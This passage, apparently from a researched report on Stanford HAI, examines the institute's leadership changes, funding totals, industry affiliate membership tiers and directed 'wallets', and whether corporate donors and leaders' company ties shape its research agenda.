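The merger gave the other leaders new roles. Li became special advisor on AI to Levin, the university's president, and kept the title of founding director. She also co-chairs the institute's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who is also a special advisor to the institute. Hennessy said the council would offer outside views and help find the resources the institute needs. Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and advisor. Emmanuel Candès, the mathematician and statistician who had founded Stanford Data Science, became an associate director responsible for computing.

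The first seed grant call after the merger kept the three research areas from 2019, added discovery and education as special interests, and invited proposals on the "spiritual dimensions" of AI. In November 2026 the institute held its fall conference and, according to Stanford HAI's *Grants*, opened a round of seed grants for health and medicine. Most of this continues earlier work. The institute has not announced whether any of the 20-to-30-person teams have started work.

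## Who pays for Stanford HAI, and the dispute over its industry ties

The large teams that Landay wants would cost more than the institute's own grants can cover. When Stanford HAI was new, press reports put its fundraising goal at $1 billion. The institute's main public statement on funding does not include that figure, and *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI*, a more recent brochure for donors, contains no target. The income in the institute's six annual reports totals about $265 million, roughly a quarter of the reported goal.

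That total leaves out gifts made directly to the endowment, the pool of invested money from which the institute draws a yearly payout. Universities commonly pay out about 5 percent a year. If the institute does the same, its 2024–25 payout of $4.6 million suggests an endowment of around $90 million, and its largest payout so far, $9.0 million in 2022–23, suggests twice as much. Even with the higher estimate, the institute would have raised less than half of $1 billion, unless it holds large pledges it has yet to collect.

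### Etchemendy's promise of independence

Etchemendy wrote in Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (October 2019) that trust in technology companies, governments and even universities had fallen, in some cases deservedly. He said the institute would seek federal research funding, foundation money, individual donations, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants, so it would not depend on any one of them.

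He also promised that the institute would stay independent, whoever funded it. "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination," he wrote. Donors could give advice, as anyone could, but the institute would make its own decisions about hiring, events and policy recommendations. It would fund applications of AI only if they aimed, directly or indirectly, to improve human wellbeing. Etchemendy still wanted the institute to hear companies' views, alongside those of the industry's critics, because companies would do the most to determine how AI affects people.

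The statement mentions a more detailed fundraising policy. One of its rules, given in Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report*, is that the institute lists contributions on its website and updates the list every year. This is more open than the university's usual practice. A Stanford representative told The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, that the university does not disclose donors' names or gift details without the donors' permission. But unless a list includes amounts, it cannot show whether the institute depends on any one donor.

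### What the accounts show

In the 2024–25 academic year, Stanford HAI took in $36.2 million: $30.3 million from "gifts and other income," $4.6 million from endowment payouts and $1.4 million from sponsored research. It spent $34.5 million: $12.6 million on research, $10.5 million on operations, $7.9 million on community and programs, and $3.5 million on faculty fellows and research scholars. It awarded $5.7 million in grants, including $3.0 million in Hoffman-Yee grants, $2.3 million in seed grants and $0.4 million in cloud computing credits.

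The earlier figures come from the institute's previous annual reports, beginning with Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021).

| Period | Income | Gifts and other income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annual report | $17.8m | $14.9m (84%) | $9.8m |
| 2020–21 | $29.7m | $24.7m (83%) | $19.8m |
| 2021–22 | $64.9m | $56.8m (88%) | $29.3m |
| 2022–23 | $77.0m | $64.9m (84%) | $20.8m |
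| 2023–24 | $39.1m | $31.9m (82%) | $30.7m |
| 2024–25 | $36.2m | $30.3m (83%) | $34.5m |

(The spending figure for 2021–22 includes a $2 million facilities upgrade that the institute left out of its printed total.)

Across the six reports, the institute took in about $120 million more than it spent. Most of this surplus came in 2021–22 and 2022–23, probably because donors made large gifts that the institute meant to spend over several years. By 2024–25 the yearly surplus had shrunk to $1.7 million, so Landay's new teams will depend on savings from earlier years or on new donors.

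In every report, the institute classes more than 80 percent of its income as gifts, or as gifts and other income, without separating companies from individuals and foundations. Company memberships probably count as "other income". Under Stanford University's *Gift Acceptance and Processing* (2021), a donor expects nothing significant in return for a gift except recognition, whereas a member company gets research projects and access to professors. Outsiders therefore cannot use the accounts to check Etchemendy's promise that the institute would not depend on a single kind of funding.

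The accounts suggest that federal research grants, one of his five sources, have stayed small. Almost all of the institute's money is private, and sponsored research, the category in which universities normally record federal grants, has never exceeded 7 percent of its income.

### How much comes from companies

Stanford HAI reported that it "secured" $22 million through its industry programs in 2024–25. That would be 61 percent of the year's income, but the two figures may not be comparable because the institute does not define "secured", which could include money companies promised for later years. For instance, a company that agreed to pay $5 million a year for three years would add $15 million to the amount secured but only $5 million to the first year's income.

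The membership list for 2022–23 gives another rough way to estimate the companies' share. Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) names seven industry funders: Accenture, Google, IBM, McKinsey, PepsiCo, the Thai financial group SCBx and Wells Fargo. Together they would have provided 9 percent of the institute's income if each had paid $1 million, the standard affiliate fee in 2022, or 45 percent if each had paid $5 million, the price of a founding membership in a later brochure. The lower figure is probably closer, because at least Accenture and McKinsey had joined as affiliates. The next year American Express, Hanwha, LVMH, PwC and SAP joined, and the institute described its affiliate program as the largest at Stanford.

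Companies have also given computing power. In 2021–22, Google and Microsoft supplied most or all of the $3.2 million in cloud credits that Stanford HAI counted among its grants. The credits made up 28 percent of the grant total. Researchers needed them for large experiments, and the companies gained a chance to get Stanford's AI researchers used to their services. By 2024–25, credits had fallen to 7 percent of the institute's grants, and the merger has since given the institute its own computing cluster.

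### The individual donors

Many of the institute's individual donors made their money in technology or finance. Reid Hoffman, who funds the Hoffman-Yee grants with Michelle Yee, co-founded LinkedIn and joined Microsoft's board in 2017. Steve and Roberta Denning supported the early seed grants, and Dalio Philanthropies, the hedge fund manager Ray Dalio's foundation, later took them over. Two of the junior faculty fellows hold posts named after Ram Shriram, an early investor in Google, and Vijay Shriram. The AI researcher Yejin Choi holds a professorship named after the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, founded by a German retail billionaire.

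Some donors also advise the institute. Hoffman chaired its advisory council for several years, with Steve Denning as a vice chair. Early members included Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, the chief technology officers of Microsoft and Facebook, and Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union. There is no public evidence that the council chooses grants or approves research, but its members can put their views to the institute's leaders far more easily than workers whose employers adopt AI.

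In 2022–23 the institute thanked the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for a gift that helped fund most of its policy and society programs, where company money would worry critics most. The foundation draws on a technology publisher's fortune, but it does not sell AI to the public or have to comply with the laws that congressional staff write.

### What a company gets for its fee

The industry affiliate program offers companies research, education and access. Every member can attend an annual conference, executive breakfasts and events with start-ups. Companies that pay more can also direct part of their fee, called a "wallet", to research and other activities that match their priorities.

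Stanford HAI's *Industry* listed three levels of membership in November 2026. The table compares them with two earlier offers, one in the August 2022 brochure *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* and the other in a 2025 Stanford HAI brochure advertising founding membership.

| Membership | Yearly fee | Wallet | Share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate, 2022 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40% |
| Founding, 2025 | $5,000,000 | $1,155,000 | 23% |
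| Strategic, 2026 | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | 55% |
| Impact, 2026 | $350,000 | $200,000 | 57% |
| Ecosystem, 2026 | $75,000 | None | 0% |

A company paying $1 million could thus direct $150,000 more in 2026 than in 2022. The price of the founding membership is less clear. The brochure calls it a "$5M annual membership" lasting three years, which would mean that a company paid $15 million and directed about $3.5 million of it. If $5 million covered all three years, the company could direct 69 percent of its fee.

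In 2022, members could use their wallets to buy "research tokens" for $85,000 each. Four tokens cost $340,000, which left $60,000 for other activities. In a brochure, the institute told companies they could choose to spend the tokens on Stanford projects that fit their "priorities and corporate agendas". The brochure also listed Landay as the professor for human-computer interaction, one of the fields on offer.

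Strategic members can now use the funds in their wallets in three ways. They can support a particular professor's project, send one of their researchers to Stanford as a visiting scholar, or pair a company expert with a professor's doctoral student. Impact members have less control over the details because their wallets support broad research themes.

Stanford HAI does not say publicly who approves the projects or how often it rejects one. Faculty have some protection because a professor has to be willing to do the work, but one who needs to pay students may find $85,000 hard to refuse.

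The rules on results are clearer. The institute promises to share the information, data and results from companies' visits with all members and the public, and it intends to release any software from the program as open source. This fits Landay's commitment to openness and prevents a member from buying results that stay secret. But strategic members get "early visibility into results", and a few months' notice could be valuable to a company deciding what to build.

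### Whether companies influence the research

In May 2024, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, criticized the institute's ties to industry. The institute advertises many of those ties itself, but it is harder to tell whether they have changed what its researchers study or conclude.

Etchemendy's promise that no outsider would set the research agenda predates the wallets' current form. In 2020–21, the institute introduced a fund that members could allocate according to their own priorities. It now tells companies that strategic members "help shape the problems", such as how businesses adopt AI, how jobs change, and how to make AI agents and robots safe on a large scale. Companies know a great deal about these problems, but they also have a financial interest in the answers, especially about jobs and safety. For example, a company planning to replace its call center staff with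 chatbots would prefer research on retraining to research on whether the layoffs were necessary.

Both statements can be true in a narrow sense. The institute still chooses its three research areas and awards its own grants, while companies choose from work that Stanford professors are willing to do. But the companies' part of the research has become large. In 2022–23 the institute allocated $4.5 million to more than 35 research collaborations with industry, almost three times the previous year's amount, and $4.8 million to its own grants, excluding cloud credits. At 2026 prices, ten strategic members could together direct $5.5 million a year, nearly as much as the institute gave in all its own grants in 2024–25. Etchemendy would have been more accurate to say that no outsider sets the agenda for the institute's own grants.

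Some projects suggest that members' interests affect which subjects get money. In 2023–24, when several banks and other financial companies were members, Stanford HAI reported that its industry collaborations had supported Percy Liang's work adding financial tasks to his center's tests of language models. They also supported research by Markus Pelger, a professor of management science and engineering, on using machine learning to design investment portfolios. The following year, the affiliate program supported Pelger's paper on statistical arbitrage, a way of trading on small, temporary differences between the prices of related assets.

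The trading research is hard to reconcile with Etchemendy's promise to fund only applications that improve human wellbeing. Better trading might help pension funds, and he did allow for indirect benefits, but almost any profitable use of AI would meet that standard. Pelger might have done the work anyway, and the institute does not say which company paid for it. The case is therefore moderate evidence that the program favors subjects useful to its members, but it is not evidence that a member influenced the findings.

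Other projects look like ordinary academic research. Noah Goodman, who works in psychology and computer science, used industry support to teach language models to search for solutions and backtrack after a mistake. The program also lists Michael Bernstein's work on simulated characters that imitate human behavior. Companies can use both, but so can other researchers, and it would be hard to call either a favor to a particular member.

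The institute has also published research that embarrassed its supporters. Liang's center launched its disclosure index in October 2023, and the institute announced "an alarming lack of transparency" among ten leading companies. They included Google, which was funding the institute, and Inflection AI, which Hoffman had co-founded. The index is good evidence that researchers can criticize a funder and keep their jobs, though it doesn't show whether others have avoided subjects that might annoy a funder.

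Landay has defended the relationship by arguing that companies learn the institute's view of AI while they pay for its research. In 2025 he took part in courses for Accenture's clients in Abu Dhabi and Singapore, and taught a session on human-centered AI at the one in Abu Dhabi. The program would be doing what he hopes if executives then involved workers in designing their next system.

There is little public evidence of that. In the institute's published testimonials, companies mostly praise access to researchers and ideas. McKinsey valued the chance to open up Silicon Valley to its clients. Chintan Mehta, a technology executive at Wells Fargo, wrote that the program had helped the bank adjust new products and "reach a better product market fit". Jeffrey Welser of IBM came closest to supporting Landay's argument when he said that the partnership helped inform the direction of the company's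 basic research. None described dropping or redesigning a product because of its effects on people. Such changes may have happened without appearing in a testimonial, but the institute would have good reason to publicize them.

Stanford HAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing a yearly list of each member's fee, the projects its wallet paid for, and who approved them. Researchers could then check whether the projects companies chose differ in subject or findings from those the institute chose.

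### Leaders with ties to AI companies

Some people have held positions at the institute and in the industry at the same time. In June 2025 Li was co-director of Stanford HAI and the founder of World Labs, a start-up that develops AI for understanding and generating three-dimensional worlds. Michael Kratsios was a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, while a visiting fellow at the institute. John Hennessy, now the advisory council's co-chair, became chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2018.

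Others have left the institute for industry. Michael Sellitto, its deputy director, helped the institute more than double in size during the pandemic, then left in June 2022 to become head of geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic. He had also worked on the AI Index, which governments and journalists use to follow the AI industry.

These ties give the institute knowledge that a purely academic group would lack. Li can speak from experience about what it costs to train a model, and a former deputy director who works at Anthropic may be able to tell colleagues there what universities need. The ties also create conflicts of interest. The institute advises governments on AI rules that could affect World Labs, and a staff member hoping for a job at an AI company might hesitate to criticize it. Li's two roles were public, so others could at least take them into account, and there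 is no public evidence that she used the institute to benefit her company.
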